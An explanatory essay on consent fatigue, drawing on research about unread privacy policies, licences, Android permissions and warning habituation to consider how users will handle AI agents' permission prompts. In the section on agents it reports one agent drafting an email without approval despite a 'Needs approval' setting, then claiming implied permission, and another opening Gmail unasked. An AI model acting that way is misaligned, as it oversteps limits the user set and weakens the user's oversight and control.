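# Consent fatigue: what the failure of privacy notices suggests about AI agents that ask permission

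## What is notice-and-choice, and what happens when an AI agent asks permission?

Notice-and-choice is an approach to privacy in which an organisation discloses what it does with people's data and treats a person's agreement, or failure to object, as permission. American privacy practice has relied on it since the late 1990s. AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks such as editing files, sending messages or buying tickets, now ask people for permission too, sometimes many times during one task. The long record of how people treat privacy notices is the best evidence from before agents existed of how people might respond to these requests.

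A woman joining a film-streaming service types in an email address, a password and a card number. The small print above the "Create account" button reads, "By continuing, you agree to our terms of service and privacy policy", with a link to each. The privacy policy is the notice. It lists the data the service collects (what she watches, on which device, roughly where she is), what the service does with them and which kinds of company receive them. Pressing the button is the choice, and it counts as agreement even if she never opens the link. Later she may find a settings page where personalised advertising is already switched on, and leaving it on counts as agreement too. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways of making the choice under the American approach: agreeing explicitly, objecting, and continuing to use the service.

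### From five principles to two

Notice-and-choice began as part of a broader set of privacy principles. In the early 1970s the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare asked a committee of officials, academics and business people what harm computerised records might do. The committee's 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, called for a federal Code of Fair Information Practice with five principles. No system of personal records may be secret. People must be able to find out what a record about them contains and how an organisation uses it, to correct it, and to stop data they gave for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Organisations that keep records must make sure the records are reliable and take precautions against misuse.

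Consent appears in only one of the five, and only for new uses. The committee wanted criminal penalties and civil remedies behind the whole code. It had also noticed that individuals had little bargaining power, because in many circumstances they had to either give up some control over their data or go without the service. The committee saw nothing inherently unfair in this trade as long as both parties helped set the terms, but the film subscriber has no say in them.

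By 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had reduced this tradition to four principles: notice, choice, access to one's own data, and security, with enforcement as a necessary support. *Privacy Online* (2000), an FTC report to Congress, called notice the most fundamental, since people can't make choices about practices they have never heard of. FTC staff had surveyed a random sample of 335 commercial websites and 91 of the 100 busiest. Among sites in the random sample that collected identifying information, 20% implemented all four principles at least in part. Because views differed on how websites should implement access and security, the agency also measured notice and choice separately from those two. By that measure, the figure was 41% in the random sample and 60% among the busiest sites.

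The survey's scoring was generous. A site earned credit for notice if it posted a privacy policy and said anything at all about what data it collected, how it used the data internally and whether it disclosed the data to others. The survey did not record whether anyone read what sites posted.

Three commissioners out of five voted to ask Congress for a law covering all four principles. According to the FTC (2000), in its announcement of the vote, Commissioner Thomas Leary agreed that some legislation was appropriate but thought that clear and conspicuous notice would be enough in most cases. The majority, he objected, had not explained why adequately informed consumers could not discipline the market themselves. It's a reasonable objection if consumers are adequately informed. Ten years later the agency's staff conceded that they were not. Notice-and-choice as companies had implemented it,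 according to the FTC's *A Proposed Framework for Businesses and Policymakers* (2010), had led to "long, incomprehensible privacy policies that consumers typically do not read, let alone understand". (The legal scholar Daniel Solove would soon argue that reading and understanding them would not be enough either.)

The staff proposed asking customers less often and at a better moment. In the staff's view, companies need not seek consent for practices that are obvious from the transaction, such as using a customer's address to deliver her parcel. For less expected practices, they should offer the choice "just in time", when the customer is entering the data or about to accept the service. An AI agent's request for permission is a just-in-time choice, so it already includes one of the standard fixes for privacy policies.

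### The European standard

European law put more weight on the quality of the agreement. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, an organisation that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate it, and a written request for consent must be distinguishable from other matters. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that issues guidance on the regulation, interprets these requirements in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). It says that scrolling down a page, continuing to use a service and blanket acceptance of terms and conditions do not count as consent. JD Supra, a legal news service, reported that the EU's Court of Justice likewise ruled that a pre-ticked box on a lottery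 website was not valid consent.

The film subscriber's single click would therefore not count as consent in Europe. The service doesn't need her consent for everything, though. Consent is one of six legal grounds for handling personal data, and another covers data necessary to perform a contract, such as her card number. The problem arises when the service asks for more than the contract requires. The European Commission gives the example of an online film service that also asks new customers about their sexual orientation or political beliefs. A customer may well think she has to agree to get the films. The Commission calls this "tied consent", which is not freely given.

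A stricter standard does not reduce the number of requests. The EDPB acknowledges that people answer several every day with clicks and swipes. After too many, the requests become less effective as warnings and people stop reading them, which the EDPB calls "click fatigue". It considers this particularly dangerous because organisations typically ask for consent to do things that would be unlawful without it. But it also accepts that a request may have to interrupt people to some extent to work. The guidelines leave companies to resolve the tension between these two points.

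### What makes consent informed

The word "informed" carries expectations from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts how, over the 20th century, the doctrine of informed consent displaced an ethos of trust in the doctor's judgement and was meant to put patients in charge of their own care. In medicine, consent distinguishes surgery from assault. According to the philosophical paper *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a competent adult who consents permits an act that would otherwise violate her rights.

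Philosophers and lawyers list the conditions for valid consent differently, but besides the competence of the person consenting, they usually require some version of these four. There must be disclosure, meaning that the person receives the relevant information. She must understand it, or at least understand what she is authorising. She must decide voluntarily, without coercion or manipulation. And she must consent to something specific, so consent to a knee operation doesn't cover the hip.

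Critics have complained that this model requires endless disclosure, since any operation carries more risks than a doctor could explain in a reasonable time. An Encyclopedia.com entry, also titled *Informed Consent*, says in reply that the doctor has to disclose only the material risks, those that a reasonable patient needs to understand in order to decide among the alternatives. Software companies' familiar defence is that they disclosed everything somewhere in a long notice, but by the medical standard a notice can fail because it contains too much.

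Of these conditions, the film sign-up does well only on disclosure, and only if a link counts as disclosure. Nothing in the process checks whether the subscriber understands the document. She can refuse, but then she gets no films. The object of her consent is every practice in the document, all accepted with one click.

### Agents and tool calls

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the term "AI agent" for a large language model combined with ordinary software so that it can use external tools. A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, which names a tool (a flight search, say) and fills in the details (Lisbon, 4 March, one adult). The software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then uses that result to write its next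 call, and this continues until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck.

A permission prompt appears after the model requests a tool call and before the tool runs. The software holds the call, shows the user what the agent is about to do, and waits for her to allow or deny it.

### One errand, several kinds of approval

Suppose a user tells an agent to book flights and a hotel for a conference in Lisbon, for under €900 in total. The agent first needs access to her calendar account, so her calendar provider opens a window asking whether the agent may see her events, and perhaps edit them. She agrees once, and the agent can typically keep using the connection for later tasks.

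Some agents then present a plan: find the free days, compare flights, book the cheapest one that fits, and reserve a hotel near the venue. Approving the plan lets her influence what the agent does before it takes any irreversible step. But the plan is only an outline, because nobody knows the airline, price or cancellation terms yet.

The user sees the details when the agent asks her to approve one action, such as paying €212 to a named airline for a named flight. This request is more specific than anything else she sees during the errand, and it comes at the last moment when she can refuse without losing anything.

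The same prompt may also let her approve future actions. "Allow once" covers only the call on the screen, while "always allow" creates a standing rule that lets later calls of the same class go through without a prompt. She could easily misjudge how broad that class is. If she picks "always allow" when the agent asks to email the hotel about a late arrival, she may have allowed email to that hotel or to anyone, depending on the product.

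How many of these requests she sees depends heavily on which agent she uses. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required explicit approval for every action that fell under a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave them nothing to approve or deny, and it opened Gmail without asking. Claude also created an email draft without asking for approval, even though "Needs approval" was selected. It said the researchers' instruction had implied permission, though a model's explanation of its own behavior may be unreliable. Michael and Roesner interpret this as automated review, in which an AI model decides whether an action may proceed without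 asking the user. They could not see how any of the five products worked internally. Companies change such settings often, so these details may already be out of date, but the broader finding that agents range from asking constantly to not asking at all is more durable.

Some of the errand may also happen out of the user's sight. Kochar and colleagues describe a trip in which the user's agent hands the booking to a travel company's agent, which makes the reservation through a booking system and passes her name and dates to a hotel's agent. All three receive her data, but she typically knows only about the agent she spoke to.

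### Four terms for what can go wrong

Consent fatigue is the decline in attention and care that follows frequent requests for agreement. The EDPB calls it "click fatigue". Reflexive approval, or rubber-stamping, means approving a request without examining what it permits. Fatigue is one cause, but hurry or trust in the agent can also lead someone to approve reflexively, even on the first prompt.

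The other two terms are measurements. The approval rate is the share of all requests, safe and unsafe, that users approve. The catch rate is the share of unsafe or unauthorised requests that a reviewer refuses. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, five of which overreach, meaning that they go beyond what the user's task authorised (for instance, travel insurance she never asked for). A user who refuses exactly those five has an approval rate of 95% and a catch rate of 100%. A user who approves those five and refuses five harmless requests has the same approval rate but a catch rate of zero. A high approval rate may mean only that most of the agent's requests are sensible. To find out whether users are checking the requests, we need to know how many of the bad ones they refused.

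Michael and Roesner think that relying on frequent prompts carries a high risk of fatigue, with users ignoring warnings or granting too much. They base this on earlier research, and their own walkthroughs did not observe ordinary users, so it remains a prediction, though a plausible one. An agent's request differs from a privacy policy in ways that could help, since it is short, comes at the moment of action, and often concerns one thing the user can recognise. But another request soon follows. Will people keep reading these requests, or will they approve them as automatically as they accept privacy policies? And what could a designer, a company or a lawmaker do to prevent that?

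## Do people read and understand privacy notices and terms of service?

Very few people read privacy notices and terms of service, and those who do often misunderstand what they permit. Even people who understand them well enough may make the same choice they would have made without reading them.

Consent can be sound even when reading the notice doesn't change someone's choice. Someone who learns that a map app tracks her location, and installs it because she wants directions, has given about as good a consent as anyone could ask for. It becomes a worry when she objects to what she has read but agrees anyway, perhaps because refusing means going without the service. The remedy depends on which of the three we are dealing with, since clearer wording doesn't help if nobody opens the document.

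### How many people open the text?

The best evidence comes from people who did not know that anyone was interested in whether they read contracts. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) used the browsing records of a large panel of American households that had agreed to install a plug-in that logged the address of every page they visited and how long they stayed. From the January 2007 records, the researchers picked out visits to the websites of 66 companies that sold software online or gave it away. Each company posted its end-user licence agreement, the contract that governs how a customer may use the program, where shoppers could read it before buying. The researchers counted how often anyone opened one of these agreements for at least a second.

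The panel made 120,545 visits of two pages or more to the companies that charged for their software, and opened the licence in 55 of them. Many of those visitors were probably only browsing, so the researchers also tried stricter definitions of a shopper. The strictest counted only people who started a checkout. When the researchers combined each person's visits over the month, they found 3,534 such cases, and in six of them the person had opened the licence. That is 0.17%, the highest rate for paid software under any definition. The median time on the licence page was 29 seconds, while the average licence for paid software ran to 2,277 words, which takes eight to ten minutes to read. In the published version, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) covered 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies, and again found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence.

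The researchers left out companies that made customers click "I agree" during checkout, so they measured only whether people look for a contract they haven't been shown. They also couldn't see whether buyers read the licence later, while installing the program.

Some industry data fill part of that gap. In *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, Sauro examined logs of about 2,500 software installations in which every user had to pass a screen showing the licence. The median user spent six seconds on that screen. These users had volunteered to give a software company feedback, so they were probably not unusually careless. In a cruder test, the software firm PC Pitstop hid the offer of a prize in its own licence. According to *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, it took four months for a user to notice the clause and claim the $1,000.

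In a well-known experiment, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. A "quick join" button let them accept the privacy policy without seeing it, and 74% used the button. An earlier version of the paper, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), reports that those who did look spent an average of 73 seconds on the privacy policy and 51 seconds on the terms of service. At an ordinary reading speed, the two documents would have taken 30 and 16 minutes. The terms included a clause, which the law professor Jeff Sovern reproduced on a consumer-law blog, that assigned each user's first-born child to the company and bound users without children until 2050. Fortune (2016) reported that 98% of the participants missed the trick clauses.

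The clause about the first-born child made the study famous, but it is weaker evidence than the reading times. The students came from one large communications class, and PCWorld reported that they believed they were helping their university with a "pre-launch evaluation" of the site, so they had some reason to assume that somebody had vetted it. A student who noticed the clause might also have laughed and clicked anyway, since no court would enforce it. But nobody can read a thirty-minute document in 73 seconds, even if they trust the site.

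Youth alone doesn't explain the result. When the same researchers ran a similar experiment with 500 adults aged 50 and over, 83% accepted terms that obliged them to hand over a kidney or an eyeball, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*. In ProMarket, Obar blames both users and the design of sign-up pages, which help people get past the policies quickly. His point is fair, and it also applies to his own experiment. A button marked "quick join" invites people to skip the policies, so the 74% figure partly measures the effect of the button.

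Surveys give higher figures for reading, and the figures vary much more. Bakos and colleagues collected three surveys of students. In one, 4% of those who shopped online said they generally read standard contracts. In another, 60% said they skimmed or read parts of a contract before agreeing to it, and in the third, about 80% said they didn't read contracts at all. The researchers suspect these answers greatly overstate reading, because students are put on the spot when asked.

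More recent polls have the same weakness. The Pew Research Center's 2023 survey of American adults found that 56% frequently clicked "agree" without reading what a privacy policy contained. The browsing logs suggest that many of the other 44% overstated how much they read. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner repeats a consumer group's figure that 94% of Australians do not read all the privacy policies that apply to them, but that would include a person who reads every policy except one.

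### What would it take to read everything?

Around 2007, a graduate student, Aleecia McDonald, asked her professor, Lorrie Cranor, what would happen if everybody read all the privacy policies on the websites they visited. Cranor replied, "Don't be ridiculous" (Tkacik, 2017, *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*), but the two of them then worked out how long all that reading would take.

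The time needed to read the privacy policy of every website a person visits in a year depends on the number of websites, the length of the policies, and reading speed. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor measured the length of the policies of the 75 most popular websites. The policies ranged from 144 to 7,669 words, with a median of 2,514. At 250 words a minute, the median policy takes about ten minutes to read.

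The number of websites was harder to find because nobody had measured it over a whole year. McDonald and Cranor used monthly figures for March 2008 from Nielsen, an audience-research company, to estimate that the average American visited 59 different sites at work and 112 at home. Multiplying these by twelve would count a site again each month a person returned to it, so they used Nielsen's weekly figures to correct for repeats. At work, people visited 25 sites a week but only 66 a month, where four weeks without repeats would have made 100. The researchers therefore kept 66% of the annual total for work and, by the same method, 74% of the total for home. That left 467 sites at work and 995 at home, or 1,462 a year. At ten minutes each, reading their policies would take 244 hours.

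They also estimated how long it takes to skim a policy. In an online study, 212 participants had to find the company's street address in one of six policies. The address was always near the end, so they had to look through the whole document. The middle estimate was 6.3 minutes per policy.

| Estimate | Sites a year | Minutes to read one policy | Hours a year, reading | Minutes to skim one policy | Hours a year, skimming |
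|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,354 | 8 | 181 | 3.6 | 81 |
| Middle | 1,462 | 10 | 244 | 6.3 | 154 |
| High | 1,518 | 12 | 304 | 11.6 | 293 |

The middle estimate is 244 hours of reading a year, or 40 minutes a day, when Americans spent about 72 minutes a day online. (The paper's concluding section gives 201 hours, but its inputs yield 244.) McDonald and Cranor also value that time at $781 billion a year for the whole country. The dollar figure deserves much less weight, since it depends on valuing an hour at work at twice the average wage and an hour at home at a quarter of it. Sites visited at work make up a third of all the sites but account for almost four-fifths of the dollar total.

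The number of sites is the least certain part of the estimate. The figure of 1,462 is probably too high, because people return to the same sites and a year likely contains proportionally more repeat visits than four weeks do. Some sites also share a policy. On the other hand, the estimate allows for only one reading of each policy a year and no time to compare rival companies' policies, although comparison was the point of publishing them. McDonald and Cranor thought that comparing policies might roughly double the time. Even half the estimate would be far more time than anyone will spend.

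Privacy policies doubled in length over more than two decades, and their median reading level rose by a school grade, according to *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021), which analysed more than a million policies from that period.

A person who clicks without reading may be behaving quite sensibly, because most of a contract deals with things that will probably never happen to her, and she can't change its terms anyway. There is some sign that people also ration their attention reasonably. Bakos and colleagues found that visitors opened the licence more often when the software was free (0.14% of visits, against 0.05% for paid software), and more often at small companies than at large ones. Visitors looked slightly more often where they had more reason for suspicion, but even there more than 99% did not look.

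This is a good defence of the reader, but not of the notice. If it is sensible to ignore a document, agreeing to it is no evidence that the reader accepts what it contains. The defence also applies poorly to AI agents. A request such as "Pay €212 to this airline?" takes seconds to read, so reading time becomes a serious excuse only when such requests come in large numbers.

### Could a few careful readers protect everyone else?

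A cleverer defence of unread contracts is that not everybody has to read them. It resembles Commissioner Leary's argument in 2000 that informed consumers could discipline the market. Suppose a minority of shoppers read the terms and refuse to buy when the terms are bad. A seller who can't tell readers from non-readers has to offer everyone the same contract, and will offer a good one if a bad one would drive away enough readers. The non-readers benefit too. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde set out this "informed minority" argument in 1979, and legal scholars have used it ever since to resist regulation of standard contracts. A US appeals court reasoned similarly in 1996, when it enforced licence terms packed inside a software box. The judge wrote that competition between vendors is what protects consumers.

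The argument is valid, but it works only if enough buyers read the terms. For example, a seller might charge $50 for a program that costs nothing to copy. Good terms, including a year of free support, would cost the seller $10 per customer. If *n* of 1,000 willing buyers read the licence and leave when the terms are bad, the seller earns 1,000 × $40, or $40,000, with good terms and (1,000 − *n*) × $50 with bad ones. Good terms are more profitable only if *n* is greater than 200. More generally, the share of buyers who read the terms must exceed the extra cost of good terms divided by the profit on a sale with bad ones.

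The 20% in this example is close to the real estimate. Bakos and colleagues used what software companies charged for a year's maintenance and support, one of the most valuable terms in a licence, to estimate that providing it cost about 20% of the product's price. About 20% of shoppers would then have to read the licence for bad terms to be unprofitable, about 200 times the share they observed. If two shoppers in a thousand read it, the seller in the example could offer bad terms, lose both, and still gain $9,900.

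Support is an expensive term, and a cheaper term would need a smaller minority of readers to influence the seller. A clause about where the parties must settle disputes might cost the seller next to nothing, in which case a handful of readers could in principle be enough. But the researchers doubt that a company would rewrite even that clause to keep one buyer in a thousand. For a free service funded by advertising, better privacy terms are unlikely to be cheap, because they mean giving up some of the uses of data that pay for the service.

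The browsing data don't prove that the contracts are bad. Companies may treat customers decently to protect their reputations, which the data can't test. Marotta-Wurgler's earlier study of 647 software licences found that almost all were harsher on buyers than the law's default rules, but not all were as harsh as the law allowed, so something may have been restraining the sellers. In an interview for NYU Law's *Focusing on the Fine Print*, she confined her conclusion to "this market" and called for studies of others. The finding still weakens the case for more disclosure, because shoppers ignored the licences however easy they were to reach, and the companies in the sample had already made them available.

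### What did Android users make of app permissions?

Licences and privacy policies are long, so people might do better with something short. Android phones in 2011 offered a good test. Before installing an app, the user saw a list of what it would be able to do, such as read her contacts or use the internet, and could either accept the whole list or cancel the installation. The list was closer to an AI agent's permission prompt than any contract is, because everyone saw it and it came just before the action.

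In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues tested separately whether people looked at an app's list of permissions, understood it, and had ever acted on it. They surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed another 25 in a coffee shop, ostensibly about how people choose apps, without mentioning their interest in security. The interviewers asked each person to find and install a coupon app on their own phone and, once they had passed the permissions page, asked what had been on it.

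Of the 24 people whose attention the interviewers could assess, four had looked at the permissions, ten hadn't looked but knew the page listed them, and ten didn't know the list existed. In the online survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they downloaded an app, almost the same as the 16.7% the interviewers observed. Self-reports and observations seldom agree so closely on this subject. But with a sample of only 24, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 37%.

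Comprehension was worse. The survey asked each respondent what three permissions, drawn from a set of eleven, allowed. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. Of the 302 people who answered all three questions, eight got them all right. On average, people got 21% of the questions right, but 53% of the answers contained at least one correct option, so many respondents had a partial idea of what the permissions allowed.

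Their mistakes followed a pattern, because Android grouped permissions under large headings and people guessed from the heading what each permission did. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". Thirty respondents correctly said that it let the app place calls, and 27 thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card. In the coffee shop, people had to explain the permissions of an app they used themselves, and they still scored only 39% on average. Nine of the 25 correctly said whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge, which is no better than guessing.

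Permissions were hard to understand partly because nobody can tell what one leaves out without knowing the others, and Android had 134. One person who got the text-message question wrong had some experience writing Android apps. Even the researchers wrote a question about the camera permission before discovering that any app could view and alter the phone's photos without any permission.

In the survey, 57% said they had at some time refused to install an app because of its permissions, but only five of the 25 interview participants could give details of having done so. One of those five had been unable to describe any permission correctly, and another had described two out of seven correctly. These two had refused out of general unease, which may have served them well, but their decisions were not informed. Only two of the 25 sometimes looked at permissions, understood them reasonably well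 and had acted on them.

Felt and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from a slightly larger group. Five of the 25 had paid attention to permissions at least sometimes and scored 70% or more on comprehension. Such people could protect everyone else by complaining about suspicious requests in reviews, which 22 of the 25 did consult while choosing an app. Here the informed minority is 20% instead of 0.2%, and it can warn non-readers directly. Reviews could plausibly protect users of an app that thousands of people install, but they can't do much for a request that an agent makes once, about one booking, to one user.

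The study doesn't show how many people would have accepted a dangerous app, because the coupon apps were ordinary ones from the official store. A participant who ignored the permissions and installed one hadn't necessarily made a mistake. In the terms used for agents, the researchers measured who checked the request but not the catch rate. The 25 people they met in person all came from the San Francisco area, although the online survey reached users across the United States and Canada. Android has since changed the system so that apps ask for most sensitive permissions while they are running. This creates a different problem, because repeated requests seem to wear people down. Three of the ten people who knew about the permission list but ignored it said that they used to look and had stopped.

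### Do shorter and clearer notices help?

The obvious response is to write better notices. In 2009, Patrick Kelley, Cranor and their colleagues introduced a "nutrition label" for privacy, modelled on the labels on food packaging. It is a grid in which each row is a kind of data and each column is a use of it, with colours to show what the company does and where the customer has a choice. In *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), they compared the label and two shorter standard formats with ordinary full-length policies and policies with a summary on top, in an online test of 764 people. People using the standard formats found information faster and more accurately, and disliked the experience less.

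That is a real gain in comprehension, but the participants had been given questions to answer, so they had a reason to read that a customer opening an account doesn't have. In *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process* (2013), Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh put a short panel of "privacy facts" on an app's main page, where people were already comparing it with its rivals, and found that the panel could steer them towards apps that requested fewer permissions. A short notice can therefore change people's choices, at least when another app will do the same job.

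In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton found that simplifying a privacy notice had little or no effect on what respondents understood, how much they disclosed, or what rights they thought they had. They showed different groups different versions of a notice, then asked for intimate details about their sexual behaviour, a situation where clear notices should matter if they matter anywhere. Some versions followed the recommended practices for clear writing and layout, and one took the form of a warning label.

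The two sets of results are compatible. Kelley's participants needed the information to answer questions or choose between two similar products. In Ben-Shahar and Chilton's experiment, people had to get past the notice to do what they had come to do, as with most notices in real life. The experiment's result also has limits, because people who answer a researcher's questionnaire may trust the researcher whatever the notice says, and people with no objection to a data practice have no reason to change their answers when they understand it better.

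Making a notice clearer doesn't necessarily change whether people say they would agree to it. *End-User License Agreements (EULAs)* tested a software licence on 810 people, who saw it either in its usual form or redesigned for readability with the same terms. People found the redesigned licence easier to use, but they considered its conditions no more or less reasonable and were no more or less likely to say they would agree. They only predicted what they would do, so the study doesn't show how people act in real purchases.

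### Notice without text

All of these experiments changed the words of a notice or their layout. In *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (2012), the legal scholar Ryan Calo says he thinks critics have given up on notice too early because they have tried only one kind. He proposes "visceral notice", which informs people through their experience of a product instead of a description of it. For example, a phone can play a shutter sound so that people nearby know someone has taken a picture. Electric cars are so quiet that pedestrians may not hear them coming, and an artificial engine noise warns them better than a written warning could. A website could look more formal when it is recording what people do, or show a user the profile it has built of her instead of describing how it builds profiles.

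Calo is right that the failure of long documents doesn't prove that every form of notice must fail, and the studies of licences and policies didn't test the kind of design he proposes. He uses findings from psychology to argue that such designs are worth trying, but he doesn't show that they lead to better privacy decisions. They can also convey only limited information. A bystander who hears the shutter sound learns that someone has taken a photograph, but not who will see it or how long they will keep it, which a privacy policy is supposed to explain. And people who hear the sound fifty times a day may stop noticing it, just as they do with dialog boxes.

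Visceral notice seems most promising when a person can perceive something as it happens, such as an agent filling in a payment form on her screen while she watches. It seems less suited to a data broker's resale of her address next year.

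## Why does repeated asking wear down attention?

Repeated requests wear down attention mainly because people respond less to things they have seen before, and because they learn, often correctly, that most requests don't matter. Experiments support the first explanation well, and millions of browser records fit the second. The evidence is much weaker for tiredness and resignation, two other proposed explanations for consent fatigue.

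Suppose an agent has been working on a user's files all afternoon, and she approves its fortieth request without reading it. She may have seen the same permission box so often that she barely notices it, which is habituation. Or the box may look so much like the cookie banners she has dismissed for years that she would have ignored even the first one. She may be mentally tired, as she would be after four hours of any demanding work. She may have reasonably concluded that this request is harmless because the previous 39 were. Or she may be resigned, in which case she might approve a request even after reading and disliking it, because she thinks she has no real alternative.

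All five causes produce the same quick click on "Allow", but they call for different remedies. For example, redesigning the permission box won't help someone who has correctly concluded that the requests are pointless, nor will a break help someone who can't refuse.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention falls after a few viewings of the same dialog and partly recovers after a break | Change the dialog's appearance or show it less often |
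| Spread to look-alike dialogs | People dismiss a dialog quickly the first time they see it if it resembles a familiar one | Give important requests a look of their own |
| Mental tiredness | After long or hard work, attention falls for everything, including unfamiliar dialogs | Ask at a better time, or allow a rest |
| Reasonable dismissal | People ignore warnings that are usually wrong and heed those that are usually right | Cut the number of false alarms |
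| Resignation | People agree to requests that they have read and object to | Make it possible to refuse without losing the service |

### How quickly people stop looking

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues describe the standard theory of habituation in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. When a person first sees something, her brain forms a model of it, then compares what she sees later with that model. If the two match, her response automatically weakens. It partly recovers after a period without the stimulus or when the stimulus visibly changes. Brock Kirwan, one of the researchers, doesn't consider this a defect, because a brain has no reason to give its full resources to everything (Temple University, 2017).

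Repeated asking wears down attention quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings and found that the response of the visual areas dropped dramatically on the second viewing.

Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people for five days. Each day they put them in a scanner, tracked their eyes, and showed them 40 different warnings four times each. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half changed between viewings, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. On average, people's eyes came to rest on 9.1 points of a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly. The researchers had also predicted that it would recover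 more overnight, but it did not.

The participants also saw pictures of ordinary software, including 20 new ones each day. The researchers compared responses to repeated and new pictures to separate habituation from the tiredness of lying in a scanner. But the participants had nothing at stake. Looking less at a warning also doesn't always lead to a worse decision, because someone who recognises it at a glance may already know what to do.

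To see whether people's decisions changed as well, Vance and colleagues built an Android app store, which 102 students used on their own phones for three working weeks. Each weekday the students picked three apps out of ten to install and rank. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. More than a third of these lists included one that the researchers had told the students never to accept, such as permission to delete their photos or sell their browsing data. The students had passed a quiz on the forbidden permissions, so they understood them, whereas the Android users in Felt and colleagues' study were often confused about permissions. The students' catch rate is the share of apps with a forbidden permission that they refused.

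Among students whose lists always looked the same, the catch rate fell from 87% to 55%. The students saw fewer than five lists a day on average. In the study's statistical model, each further list lowered the odds of a refusal by just under 3%. That change is too small to notice from one list to the next, but over 71 lists, the average for the whole experiment, it reduces odds of eight to one to little better than even. Among students whose lists kept changing in appearance, the catch rate fell only to 76%.

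Vance and colleagues raise a rival explanation. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they may have learned that the danger wasn't real. The researchers answer that this was equally true for the students with changing lists, who kept refusing more often. That is a good argument that the rival explanation doesn't account for the 21-point gap between the groups. If the changing lists had worked simply by looking more alarming, they should have helped from the first day, but both groups started with a catch rate of 87%. Neither point explains why the rate still fell by 11 points among students with changing lists. Those students may have habituated to the changes too, noticed that nothing ever went wrong, or lost interest in an assignment that paid them $40 and some course credit.

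### Dialogs that look alike

People can be habituated to a dialog they have never seen before. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in twelve versions that differed in wording and presentation. Polite wording made users less likely to consent, although findings in social psychology suggest that people agree more often to polite requests. Button labels that presented the decision as voluntary also made users less likely to consent.

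Böhme and Köpsell argue that licence agreements have trained people to click through dialogs that interrupt them and demand acceptance. The more a dialog resembles a licence agreement, the more blindly people accept it, and a polite request resembles one less. The researchers distinguished considered answers from automatic ones by how long people took to answer and whether they opened the online help.

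The large number of users makes the result hard to dismiss, and people who install a privacy tool presumably care about privacy more than most. The explanation is less certain, because Böhme and Köpsell could observe what people did with their dialog but not how many licence agreements they had clicked through before. People who see a button that presents the decision as voluntary also learn that they can refuse. Some who refused may have read the dialog whatever its buttons looked like, and would otherwise have thought they had to agree.

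In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested the spread of habituation more directly by controlling what people saw beforehand. They paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small box showed the participant's score, and the participant had to click "continue". A different dialog also appeared once, apparently from one of the websites that the pictures came from. Half of the participants saw it after the first picture, before any score boxes. The rest saw it after the fifteenth picture, when they had already dismissed fourteen score boxes.

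The dialog that looked most like the score box asked for access to the user's location. The odds that Vance and colleagues report imply that about 25% of people allowed this when the dialog came first and about 46% when it came after the score boxes. For a dialog asking to install a browser extension, which looked slightly less similar, the share rose from about 25% to 39%, though this increase could plausibly be due to chance. The share did not change significantly for two dialogs that looked quite different, one for saving a program and one for opening a spreadsheet with macros (small programs inside the file).

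So fourteen harmless boxes in a few minutes were enough to make people careless about a security request they had not seen before. It is less certain that visual similarity caused this, because the four dialogs also asked for different things. Hardly anyone agreed to save the program in either position, perhaps because people find an unexpected program suspicious whatever the box looks like. Vance and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

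The result is a problem for software designers, who usually try to make all the dialogs in a product look alike. If an agent uses the same dialog design to ask to open a folder and to delete one, the user may get used to approving the harmless requests and then approve the dangerous one too.

### Making people look

If people miss important information because they no longer look at it, a dialog that makes them look should help. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Your Attention Please* with "attractors", changes to a dialog that draw the eye to its most important field. Some only made the field more conspicuous, while others also blocked the risky button until the user had waited or done something. One version revealed the field's text gradually over four seconds, another required the user to run the mouse pointer across the text, and the most demanding required the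 user to retype it, with pasting disabled.

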